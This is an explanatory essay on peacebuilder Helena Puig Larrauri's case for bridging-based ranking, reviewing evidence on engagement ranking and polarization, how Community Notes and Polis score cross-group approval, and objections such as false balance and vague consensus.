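# Helena Puig Larrauri's case for bridging-based ranking and recommender systems

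## Who Helena Puig Larrauri is and why she opposes ranking by engagement

Helena Puig Larrauri is a peacebuilder and co-founder of Build Up, a non-profit that works on peacebuilding and technology. Peacebuilders are civilians who use non-violent means to reconcile hostile groups and change the conditions that keep them hostile. She argues that social media platforms make this work harder by giving extra reach to content that sets groups against each other. She supports designs that would give more reach to content valued by people on different sides of a conflict, an approach researchers call bridging-based ranking.

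Her criticism concerns recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Large platforms rely heavily on engagement-based ranking, which predicts how likely a user is to react to each item, for example by commenting, sharing or spending time on it, and favours the items with the highest predictions. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Such a system therefore treats a user who stops to read something appalling, or replies to denounce it, as interested.

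### Her work and her statements on bridging

Puig Larrauri has spent more than a decade advising UN agencies and other organizations in conflict settings, according to Inclusive Peace's profile, *Helena Puig Larrauri*. She also advises the United Nations Mediation Support Unit on digital technologies and is a fellow of Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs. She sees value in technology. In an interview with Ashoka's Konstanze Frischen, reposted by YouMeWe, she describes working with the UN in Yemen, where her team used WhatsApp to consult women whom security and logistics would otherwise have kept out of the peace process.

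Her fullest statement on platform design is *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, an essay she wrote with Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2023. Stray, the first author, designs recommender systems at the University of California, Berkeley, and Iyer, the second, directs the Psychology of Technology Institute. The essay presents bridging as the fourth of six design strategies and gives it two paragraphs. One of these includes a suggestion from peacebuilders in Build Up's network that users be able to flag accounts that promote positive interaction.

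Her solo writing on the subject is less substantial. In November 2025 she wrote *Peace in the Digital Age*, the introduction to an issue of the magazine *Peace in Progress* that Build Up co-edited with the Catalan peace institute ICIP. The issue's article on bridging, *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, is by the researcher Luke Thorburn. Puig Larrauri endorses it in her introduction, where she places Thorburn's examples among the "excellent use cases of AI for deliberation" and asks how such designs could reach the mainstream. She answers that peacebuilders and mediators should try to influence how companies design digital spaces, as well as become more skilled at working in them.

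Her other statements support changing the ranking without naming bridging. In the Frischen interview she calls herself "very supportive of, and part of" the debate about making algorithms optimize for something other than engagement, but then asks why any company would do it. Her 2023 paper proposing a tax on polarization starts from the same doubt. Build Up's summary of the paper, *Societal Divides as a Taxable Negative Externality of Digital Platforms* (2023), describes companies as unlikely to make changes that limit engagement. Neither the summary nor her article for ICTworks, *Negative Externalities of Digital Platforms Should Be Taxed* (2023), mentions bridging. Guy Banim wrote Build Up's later report on measuring platforms' effects, *Very Large Online Platforms* (2025), with her guidance. She has endorsed bridging in her own name, but the reasoning behind it comes from the essay she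 co-wrote and from other people's research.

### The kind of conflict she wants to keep

Puig Larrauri is a peacebuilder, but she, Stray and Iyer hold that conflict is part of how societies improve and that justice sometimes requires it. They do not want less conflict online, and they think suppressing all conflict would be "authoritarian pacification".

They rely on a distinction from political science between issue-based and affective polarization. Issue-based polarization is the distance between people's positions on particular questions, such as the level of a tax, and it can be large without doing harm. Affective polarization is growing dislike, distrust and animosity towards people because of the group they belong to. It is dangerous because a dispute about something specific, which the parties might settle, turns into a dispute about who they are.

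Puig Larrauri gives an example from northeast Iraq in the Frischen interview. Build Up and its partners analysed Facebook conversations there and found that users had come to associate opinions with Arab or Kurdish identity. People accepted or rejected a statement based more on the speaker's group than on what was said. Arguments can no longer change anybody's mind in such a debate, and she considers violence a likely result.

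Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri distinguish constructive conflict, in which opponents fight over issues but still recognize each other's dignity, from destructive conflict, in which they deny it. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, quoted in the essay, makes the same distinction between adversaries and enemies. The essay's stated goal for platform design is to encourage constructive conflict, without eliminating conflict or ruling on which party is right. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that platforms are not equipped to make such rulings and that nobody should give them the power to do so.

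### The argument for changing the design

The essay's case comes down to four claims:

1. Hostility between groups builds up long before anyone is violent.
2. Ranking by engagement rewards divisive content, so that even moderate publishers and politicians produce it.
3. Removing posts cannot solve the problem, because much of the speech that escalates conflict breaks no rule.
4. Platforms therefore have to change their design.

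The claim about early hostility comes from conflict research that long predates social media. The psychologist Morton Deutsch observed in 1969 that the parties to a destructive conflict tend to keep fighting after the original quarrel has stopped mattering. As the conflict grows, each side turns from persuasion to threats, demands more uniformity from its own members, and hands leadership to its militants. A later model by Pruitt and Kim traces escalation through perceptions, patterns of behaviour and the structure of society. People with few ties across the divide see harsh acts by the other group, come to expect more of them, and organize to protect themselves, which the other group observes in turn. Most of this process happens before violence breaks out, so a platform that acts only at that point has missed it. Strong institutions and trusted ways of resolving disputes can stop the spiral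 before it becomes violent.

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri describe two groups of people who have an incentive to be divisive. Some set out to inflame conflict for money or power, and open platforms let them harass and manipulate strangers on a large scale. One proposed remedy is to limit strangers' reach. Others would rather be moderate but find that they lose their audience when they are. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in 2018 that his company's most divisive content was spreading furthest, and blamed a ranking change that favoured comments and reshares. European politicians complained of the same pressure. Ben Sasse, then a US senator, reported that celebrities who tried to give up outrage went back to it when their numbers collapsed.

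Platforms can cause division without wanting it. Puig Larrauri's ICTworks article points out that polarizing content drives away advertisers and invites regulation, and she treats polarization as a by-product of pursuing engagement, much as smoke is a by-product of manufacturing. The article does not claim that social media is the main driver of conflict, or that its harms outweigh its benefits.

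Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri object to content moderation, the removal or demotion of posts that break a platform's rules, mostly because of what it misses. Speech that prepares people for violence often expresses fear and talks of protecting children, without any slur or threat. Its danger depends on local history, which moderators working through millions of posts cannot assess. A rule against it would also catch ordinary crime reporting, which people need for their safety. Moderation error rates also differ between languages, so when two groups speak different languages, enforcement will always favour one of them. The group that loses more posts will see bias and may gain a grievance. The three accept that aggressive moderation may be necessary when a conflict is at a violent peak, but they deny that it can address what led to the violence.

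Puig Larrauri's further objection comes from her work as a peacebuilder. In Ashoka's *Engage With The Signal*, she says that hate speech is a symptom, and that a platform that deletes it without addressing its roots is only "burying the signal". Deletion denies people the experience of being listened to, which peacebuilders try to give everyone because, in her view, it is what eventually changes behaviour.

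Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri propose six strategies: reducing the weight of engagement signals where they reward divisiveness; collecting feedback that separates approval from reaction; making it harder for people who profit from conflict to reach large audiences; promoting bridging content; showing users messages designed to foster constructive conflict; and supporting peacebuilders who work on the platforms. They write that the first has the most empirical support, but say only that bridging "could" change what people produce. They also note that a platform can't promote constructive posts unless someone is already writing them.

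### Does engagement ranking favour divisive content?

The best-known evidence in the essay comes from inside Facebook, which removed predicted comments and shares from the formula that ranked political content. According to the press reports that Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite, visits to the platform fell by 0.18%, while "anger" reactions fell by more than 50%. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined. An earlier change to the ranking of health content had cut misinformation by 12% and negative interactions by 7%.

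Visible anger dropped sharply with only a very small loss of visits, which is about as good a result as a critic of engagement ranking could hope for. But an anger reaction is a click that shows how people responded to the posts in front of them, and it is weak evidence of what they think of the other side after they log off. Some of the drop may also have come from users seeing fewer political posts, which the figures in the essay do not rule out.

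Milli and colleagues ran a cleaner test from outside the platform, and the 2023 essay had already cited an early version of it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. People choose whom they follow, but if the ranked feed is angrier than the chronological one, that choice cannot be the whole explanation.

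Posts in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed. The table gives the differences between the feeds in units of standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
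| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that engagement ranking simply gives people what they want. Participants wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a different method. In autumn 2024, it compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well (a correlation of 0.30),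 but posts that the algorithm promoted ran slightly against them (−0.15). Epstein and colleagues suspect that the cause is replies, which X's ranking weights far more heavily than likes and which people often use to confront views they reject, but they have not yet tested this causally.

Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy close to the essay's second strategy. They re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person wanted to see more like them. Anger and partisanship fell, but almost entirely because tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The pool of tweets was small, and a variant that used hostility to break ties avoided the problem. But the result still suggests that asking each user separately what they like can produce a calmer feed that is just as one-sided. Bridging-based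 ranking instead favors posts approved by people who usually disagree.

The paper acknowledges that the study captured a single moment and that its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Divisive content is also not necessarily extreme. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment by Huszár and colleagues on about two million Twitter users, which found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. With those qualifications, there is good evidence that engagement ranking favours divisive content, at least on Twitter. The evidence that publishers and politicians then write more of it comes mainly from their own testimony and from leaked company documents.

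### Does it make people more hostile?

The evidence here supports the essay much less. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta staff altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users and surveyed their attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much 23,377 people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. The share of such content fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group, and stayed down for three months. Users saw less uncivil language, but neither their affective polarization nor any of seven other attitudes measurably changed. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

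This result is evidence against the "filter bubble" theory, which says that feeds cause polarization by showing people only their own side. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri had already rejected that theory. They argue that social media broadens most users' sources of information, that the divisions mostly predate it, and that more exposure to opponents does little or can even backfire. Contact seems to reduce hostility when it is between people of equal status who share a goal. The three cite the Nyhan experiment as support.

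A second experiment is harder to reconcile with their argument because it removed engagement ranking. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Users spent much less time on both platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but they saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. After three months, neither affective nor issue-based polarization had changed significantly. A third experiment, which removed reshared posts, did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

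Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri reply that these studies measured short-term effects on average individuals, whereas their concern is a slow process that affects a whole society and often especially vulnerable people. Changing one person's feed does not change what politicians and publishers write, or what that person's relatives repeat. In South Sudan, peacebuilders found that hate speech from Facebook reached front-line fighters who had no internet access.

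The reply is right that the experiments could miss a larger effect. If engagement ranking has shaped what everybody posts, a user with a chronological feed still reads posts written to do well under engagement ranking. But this doesn't show that the larger effect exists, and the same reply could be used to defend the theory against almost any experiment on individuals.

Two later studies partially support it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023; 4,965 people completed the study. Switching the algorithm on shifted political opinions 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not shift them back, apparently because users kept following the activist accounts it had introduced to them. So an experiment that only switches an algorithm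 off can miss a real effect. But affective polarization, the outcome that matters most to Puig Larrauri, did not change in either case. The second study, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), examined the debate as a whole and found that a chronological feed consistently made it less segregated, an effect that measurements of individuals do not show. The essay predicts this sort of system-wide effect, although a segregated debate is not necessarily hostile.

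The users themselves may also be the problem. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform similar to TikTok and replaced the personalized feed of two million users with randomly chosen posts, while six million others kept the usual ranking. Kalra tracked "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that a classifier scored as abusive, focusing on attacks on India's Muslim minority. Users with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts but became 18% more likely to share the ones they saw, and survey answers showed no difference in political attitudes. The users who had previously seen the most toxic content reduced their use of the platform the most and reported spending more time on others. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%.

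That is strong evidence that demand for hateful content does not disappear when an algorithm stops supplying it. It is weaker evidence against the essay's account of incentives, because the change reached only 1% of the platform's users and, as Kalra notes, left creators with the same reasons to post as before. Random selection is also a cruder change than anything Puig Larrauri and her co-authors propose. It cut the time people spent on the platform by 35%, while Facebook's narrower change to political ranking reduced visits by 0.18%. In Kalra's simulations, a mixture of diverse and personalized posts reduced the spread of toxic content with less risk of driving users away.

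## How ranking by cross-group approval works

The idea of bridging that Puig Larrauri supports comes largely from Luke Thorburn and Aviv Ovadya, a researcher affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines a system as bridging to the extent that it increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides" and so makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. Whether a feed is bridging therefore depends on effects such as raising trust between hostile groups, not on how it selects posts or what its designers intended.

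Platforms can't measure how each of millions of posts changes trust between groups, so designers usually count diverse approval instead, meaning approval of an item by people who tend to disagree with each other. Ovadya and Thorburn consider this signal particularly promising, partly because praise from an unexpected source may prompt people to reconsider. But they acknowledge that the evidence for it is limited, and that puppy videos could win approval from every group without improving political debate.

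A reader can disagree with a post and still approve of it as fair or informative. The 2023 essay by Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cites a laboratory experiment in which people were more willing to press a "respect" button than a "like" button on content they disagreed with. A platform that offers only a "like" button will therefore miss some of the approval from people on the other side of a divide.

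Bridging also differs from showing people the other side's posts, because a bridging post can come from the reader's own side as long as the other side values it too. A liberal's attack on conservatives exposes conservative readers to an opposing view but builds no trust. Ovadya and Thorburn share the essay's doubt that mere exposure to opponents helps. A platform that rewarded exposure could increase it while relations between its users got worse.

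### A worked example

Suppose a platform has two groups of 100 users each, and the groups usually disagree with each other. Post P gets 95 approvals from the first group and 30 from the second. Post Q gets 60 from the first and 58 from the second.

| Way of scoring | Post P | Post Q | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 125 | 118 | P |
| Lowest approval rate in any group | 0.30 | 0.58 | Q |
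| Product of the two approval rates | 0.285 | 0.348 | Q |

P wins on total approvals because its popularity in one group makes up for its rejection in the other. Q wins on the other two measures, which also have the advantage of ignoring group size, so a minority keeps its influence over the ranking. If the first group had 900 members and approved at the same rates, P's lead in total approvals would grow from 7 to 287, but the last two rows of the table would stay the same.

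The two bridging measures can still rank posts differently. Scoring by the lowest rate uses only the least favourable group's approval, so a post with approval rates of 0.99 and 0.58 would only tie with Q. Scoring by the product would put that post well ahead.

The "group-informed consensus" ranking in Polis is based on multiplying the groups' approval rates. Polis is an open-source tool for online dialogue that Taiwan has used in consultations on digital policy. Participants see short statements one at a time and agree, disagree or pass. Polis then places people with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map and divides them into two to five groups. The organizers do not have to ask anyone about party or ethnicity, because the groups come from the votes.

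Polis also reports how much each cluster supports each statement. In his article for ICIP, Thorburn treats this as a separate approach to bridging, which represents the whole range of opinion instead of picking out common ground. People in polarized societies tend to think the other side's views are more extreme than they are. A breakdown by group can correct this misperception, but a count of likes cannot, because it doesn't show who gave them.

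### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known use of diverse approval is Community Notes, the feature on X that adds user-written context to posts. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021. Contributors must have a verified phone number, a clean record and at least six months of activity on X, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.

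X works out who has which point of view from the ratings themselves. It uses matrix factorization, a method that explains a table of ratings by a few hidden numbers for each rater and each item. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the model that X's scoring systems share:

1. Contributors rate a note "helpful" (which counts as 1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0).
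2. The software looks for the numbers that best fit all the ratings in the formula *rating ≈ overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor*.
3. X compares the note intercept with a threshold.

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. The factors place raters and notes on a line, with people who rate alike close together. The model adds the product of the rater's factor and the note's factor to the predicted rating. This raises the prediction when the two are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides, which accounts for partisan agreement. The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note after the model has allowed for their generosity and their side.

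Here is an example, with invented numbers, of why a one-sided note fails. Suppose raters in two camps have factors of +1 and −1, their intercepts are all zero, and the overall mean is 0.2. To pass, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40, X's longtime standard threshold.

| Ratings received | Share "helpful" | Note intercept | Note factor | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 "helpful" from one camp, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
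| 50 from each camp, of which 40 are "helpful" and 10 "not helpful" | 80% | 0.60 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 100 "helpful" from one camp, none from the other | 100% | 0.13 | 0.67 | No |

For the first note, the model has to predict a rating of 1 in one camp and 0 in the other. The midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting the overall mean of 0.2 leaves an intercept of 0.30. The factor term accounts for the difference between the camps. Nine-tenths of the raters liked the note, but this doesn't raise the intercept because most of them came from the same camp.

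The third note has ratings from only one camp, so many combinations of intercept and factor would add up to the required 0.8. The software selects one by penalizing large numbers, and it penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors. Most of the 0.8 therefore goes into the factor. In effect, the model treats praise from one side as partisan until the other side has rated the note too.

This rule is more lenient than scoring by the lowest group approval rate. If posts P and Q were notes and kept their approval rates, P would get an intercept of 0.425 and pass, while Q would get 0.39 and narrowly fail. The model corrects for how many people from each camp rate a note, but strong enthusiasm in one camp can still outweigh moderate dislike in the other.

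X therefore has further safeguards. Andreou and Sirivianos report that it rejects notes whose factor is 0.5 or more in either direction, which limits how lopsided a published note can be. P, with a factor of 0.325, would pass this test. X also requires a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, filters raters by their record, and considers the reasons raters select. It uses additional models for particular topics and groups of users.

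The intercept nevertheless largely determines which notes X publishes. When Andreou and Sirivianos estimated the model themselves from X's public data, the published note had the higher intercept in 99.3% of possible pairs of one published and one rejected note.

### More than one divide

The Community Notes model places everyone on a single line, which in practice runs roughly from the political left to the right. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. They found a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding it reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third line barely helped.

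The second divide matters to which notes X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly split left from right. X had published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding a second line would not by itself get the furthest notes published, because their intercepts are low in both versions of the model. Someone would still have to decide whether a note should bridge both divides or just one.

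That decision would be harder in many places where peacebuilders work. The 2023 essay describes an election campaign on the Kenyan coast in which Twitter users formed three camps around three parties. Three groups cannot all be equally far apart on one line, so a model like X's would have to place one of them between the other two. Another problem is that small language communities have too few raters. Notes in Greek script received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and Andreou and Sirivianos attribute most of the Greek notes' lower publication rate to this shortage.

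### From notes to feeds

Other companies have copied the feature. Meta's Community Notes requires agreement between people who have disagreed about earlier notes. Meta offers it on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States and is beginning to test it in 16 Latin American countries. TikTok and YouTube have run their own trials, according to Thorburn's article for ICIP.

All of these systems decide whether to attach a note to a post. Puig Larrauri and her co-authors have a more ambitious goal: they want bridging to influence the order of the posts themselves. Ovadya and Thorburn explain that a platform could do this by adding a prediction of diverse approval to the weighted sum of predicted reactions that already ranks the posts. A very small weight would hardly change the feed, and a larger one would reduce engagement or relevance somewhat. The platform would have to rely on predictions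 because most posts are too new, or have too few readers, for it to count approvals from each group.

Facebook has experimented with a similar approach. It tested "diverse positive motifs", patterns of reaction meant to identify good conversations about civic matters, according to internal documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Public examples of bridging on large platforms still covered only limited areas when Ovadya and Thorburn wrote.

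Platforms can also score the text itself, which requires no information about groups and can be done as soon as someone has written a comment. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built free classifiers that rate comments for qualities such as curiosity, compassion, nuance and respect. But it isn't always possible to tell why a comment got its score, and Thorburn considers such tools less suitable where people need to see that a process is fair. Ovadya and Thorburn write that signals based on patterns of approval transfer more easily between languages. That should matter to Puig Larrauri, whose essay objects to content moderation partly because its error rates differ between languages.

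### The Israeli and Palestinian dialogues

Thorburn's main example from peacebuilding is a series of online dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, held from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The organizers recognized three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They did this because treating the conflict as two-sided could have marginalized Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each group first held its own dialogue, with about 100 participants in total, and about 120 people then joined a dialogue between all three groups.

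The separate dialogues were meant to build trust. Participants named "red lines" that they would not cross or accept the other side crossing. One of the Israeli Jewish group's red lines was justifying the attack of October 7, 2023. This caused concern when Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed the results, because it seemed to forbid any discussion of why the attack had happened. They agreed to distinguish justifying the attack, which meant claiming it was morally right, from explaining its causes.

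In every dialogue, participants wrote anonymous answers to questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read them all, so software estimated the missing votes. To select promising statements, the organizers scored each one by its lowest rate of agreement in any group, including groups defined by characteristics such as age. Because one wrong estimate for a small subgroup could give a good statement a low score, they also used the Community Notes model, with a penalty for statements that leaned to one side.

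A language model condensed the selected statements into a short list, and native speakers and representatives of each side checked the wording. Finally, the participants voted on the list themselves, with no AI involved in the count. The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, shown here with the level of support in whichever group supported each one least:

- an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages (92%)
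- recognition of both sides' trauma (90%)
- an international fund to lay the foundations of a long-term solution (93%)
- the inclusion of civil society in peacebuilding discussions (94%)
- a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza (93%)

The participants also agreed on five messages to people in the region. Support ranged from 84% for demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion to 96% for recognizing both peoples' right to self-determination.

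This much agreement during a war is impressive, and many people had doubted that a joint dialogue could work at all. But the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and Konya and colleagues warn that the participants' views do not represent those of Israelis and Palestinians in general. There was also no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the agreement came from the ranking and how much from the months of preparation with facilitators, which users of a social media feed don't get. Thorburn expects bridging to have an effect, at least in the short term, mainly through local and regional projects run by peacebuilders and civil society.

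### What the essay borrows and adds

Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite Ovadya and Thorburn for the principle of favouring posts that appeal to people across party lines. Their essay gives three examples: Community Notes and Polis, which also feature prominently in Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems*, and a Facebook survey that rated news sites as trustworthy only if they had wide support. Ovadya and Thorburn in turn take from Stray's earlier work the aim of improving conflict without removing it. Puig Larrauri has not proposed a ranking formula of her own.

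The essay's most distinctive addition is the local peacebuilders' idea of letting users flag accounts that promote peace. Users would draw on local knowledge that no voting formula includes, and they would judge accounts by what they do over time. The essay doesn't work out the details. A platform would still need to check that the flags came from more than one side, or each group could recommend its own advocates.

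Puig Larrauri also hopes that rewarding bridging posts would lead people to write more of them. *Bridging Systems* includes the same hope, but her essay gives it more support by citing testimony from publishers and politicians. If they changed their tone to suit one algorithm, they might do so again for another. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how large that response would be.

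## False balance, vague agreement and manipulation

A ranking based on diverse approval gives every group some power to hold back posts it dislikes. That is useful when the posts are partisan attacks, but it is a problem when a group dislikes a post because it is true or because it demands a change that would burden the group.

### When one side rejects the truth

Suppose 100 people from each of two camps rate an accurate note, and 95% of one camp but only 20% of the other find it helpful. In the simplified Community Notes example used earlier, with an overall mean of 0.2, the note gets an intercept of 0.375 and misses the threshold of 0.40. If five more people in the second camp had found it helpful, it would have been published. A platform that scored notes by their lowest approval rate would give it 0.20 and rank it near the bottom. A false note that flattered the first camp could draw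 the same ratings and would then get the same score, because the calculation doesn't depend on the evidence.

DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes something like this happening in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Right-wing influencers and X's owner, Elon Musk, spread claims that the count was rigged against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Their supposed evidence was screenshots of the Associated Press website taken while it was updating its results. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and fact-checkers quickly covered the story. Both people and AI programs submitted corrective notes, but none got through the rating process. DiResta, who signed up as a rater in 2022, still thinks crowdsourced corrections can reach people who distrust professional fact-checkers.

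The pattern extends well beyond one election. Among notes with at least five ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2% of those about scams and fraud, but only 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. With bridging, then, the share of notes published is lowest on the topics where conflict is worst. The figures don't measure how many of the unpublished notes were accurate, and people may well write worse notes about Gaza than about fake giveaways.

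Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri's general answer is that platforms should not judge who is right. They point to mediators, who take what the essay calls a "multi-partial" approach by looking at a conflict from each party's perspective, trying to understand their interests and respecting everyone's dignity. This is a good argument against letting a company decide which side of a war is just. It is much weaker for a ballot count, where there is a fact to check and staying neutral helps whoever is spreading the false account.

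In her 2025 introduction, Puig Larrauri describes truth as "dialogical", meaning that it reflects a social consensus that holds until someone constructively challenges it. She argues that social media has split this consensus into separate ones for different groups, so that people believe others because of who they are. If she is right, many raters in a badly polarized society will reject a note because of who supports it, and cross-group approval will be scarcest where she most wants to use it.

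### A minority with a grievance

Demands raise a different issue from facts. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a platform's users, and 90% of its members approve of a post calling for an inquiry into police abuse, while only 15% of the majority do. Diverse approval would rank the post low, but so would a simple count, since only 22.5% of all users approve. Now suppose the majority makes a demand that 90% of its own members and 15% of the minority approve of. A simple count would give it 82.5%, but scoring by the lowest approval rate in any group would give it 15%, the same low score as the minority's post.

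So bridging protects minorities from being outvoted, but the two vetoes are not equally valuable. When neither group's demand gets attention, a group that is content with how things are loses little, while a group that needs change loses a way of asking for it. Puig Larrauri objects that deleting hate speech hides a signal. Ranking a grievance so low that people don't see it could do the same, even though the post stays online.

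The size of this problem depends on the design. A feed could give diverse approval a modest weight among other signals, so a post that scored low on diverse approval would still reach some readers. Community Notes is harsher because X either shows a note to everyone or doesn't.

In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) propose a partial remedy for comment sections. They borrow a rule called justified representation from the theory of committee elections. If a platform has *n* users and highlights *k* comments, then in every group of at least *n/k* users who all approve of the same comment, at least one member must approve of a highlighted comment. As in Polis, users' own approvals determine the groups. The software first picks comments until it satisfies the rule, then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

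Revel and colleagues tested the rule on comments about campus protests from two online sessions, each with about 300 participants, choosing eight comments for each of ten questions. When they ranked comments by their lowest approval rate among left, centre and right, 15% of participants approved of none of the eight. Adding the rule cut that to 4%. On average, the total diverse-approval score was only 1.06 times as high without the rule as with it. In theory the rule could reduce the score far more, to a tenth when there are ten places. The reduction stays small when opinion falls into a few fairly united groups, which is also when bridging is most relevant. The researchers re-ranked old comments using partly estimated votes, and they say that a platform would need to test the method on live users.

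This improvement is easy to make, but it guarantees little. With eight places, it protects only groups of at least 12.5% of users. The minority members who want the police inquiry make up 9% of users, so all of them could go unrepresented unless the platform highlighted at least twelve comments. Even a group that qualifies may get only one comment that one of its members likes, and that comment need not be about the police. The rule also does nothing for accuracy, since a false claim that a large group believes can be highlighted in the same way as a true one. The rule therefore partly answers the false-balance objection for demands, but the objection mostly stands for facts, and a platform that uses bridging still needs some other way to get accurate corrections in front of people.

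### Vague agreement and unpublished notes

Content that wins approval across groups may have little value. In his article for ICIP, Thorburn concedes that people find it far easier to agree on platitudes about a harmonious future than on clauses for a peace agreement. He compares this to a familiar move in diplomacy, in which negotiators who can't agree on how to divide benefits and burdens agree to divide them "fairly" and leave the dispute for later. Revel and colleagues give the example of a site for Celtics and Knicks fans, where the only posts to appeal to both groups might be about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams.

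Thorburn sees some of this vagueness in the "values" and "visions" that came out of the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, and he is working on a method to find statements that are both bridging and unambiguous. The same dialogues also produced a specific demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. But the participants had months of preparation, and a formula that only counts approvals gives people no reason to be specific.

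He also concedes that X publishes under 10% of all notes. The figure depends on which notes one counts. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted all notes up to January 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the feature at X, left out notes with too few ratings to judge. The most recent figures come from DiResta's *Briefing* (2026), which looks at notes written by X's own AI.

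| Notes counted | Date | Share shown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | January 2025 | 7.9% | Selvam and colleagues |
| Notes with at least 5 ratings | June 2026 | 10.85% | Andreou and Sirivianos |
| Human-written notes with at least 10 ratings or a verdict | June 2026 | 10.4% | Miller and colleagues |
| Notes by X's own AI writers, including deleted ones | October 2026 | about 9% | DiResta |

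DiResta also reports that 88% of all notes still need more ratings, a share that has hardly changed in three years. So at most 12% can have been shown, and Thorburn's figure is still about right.

Thorburn attributes the low share to how thoughtful the contributors are, but that can't be the whole explanation. Of the notes still waiting, 54% have fewer than ten ratings, which Miller and colleagues describe as the effective minimum for publication, so over half of the backlog has too few ratings to test whether the notes bridge anything. A low share is also not a fault in itself, since many notes deserve to fail. How many misleading posts get a note matters more, and the one available figure is poor. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

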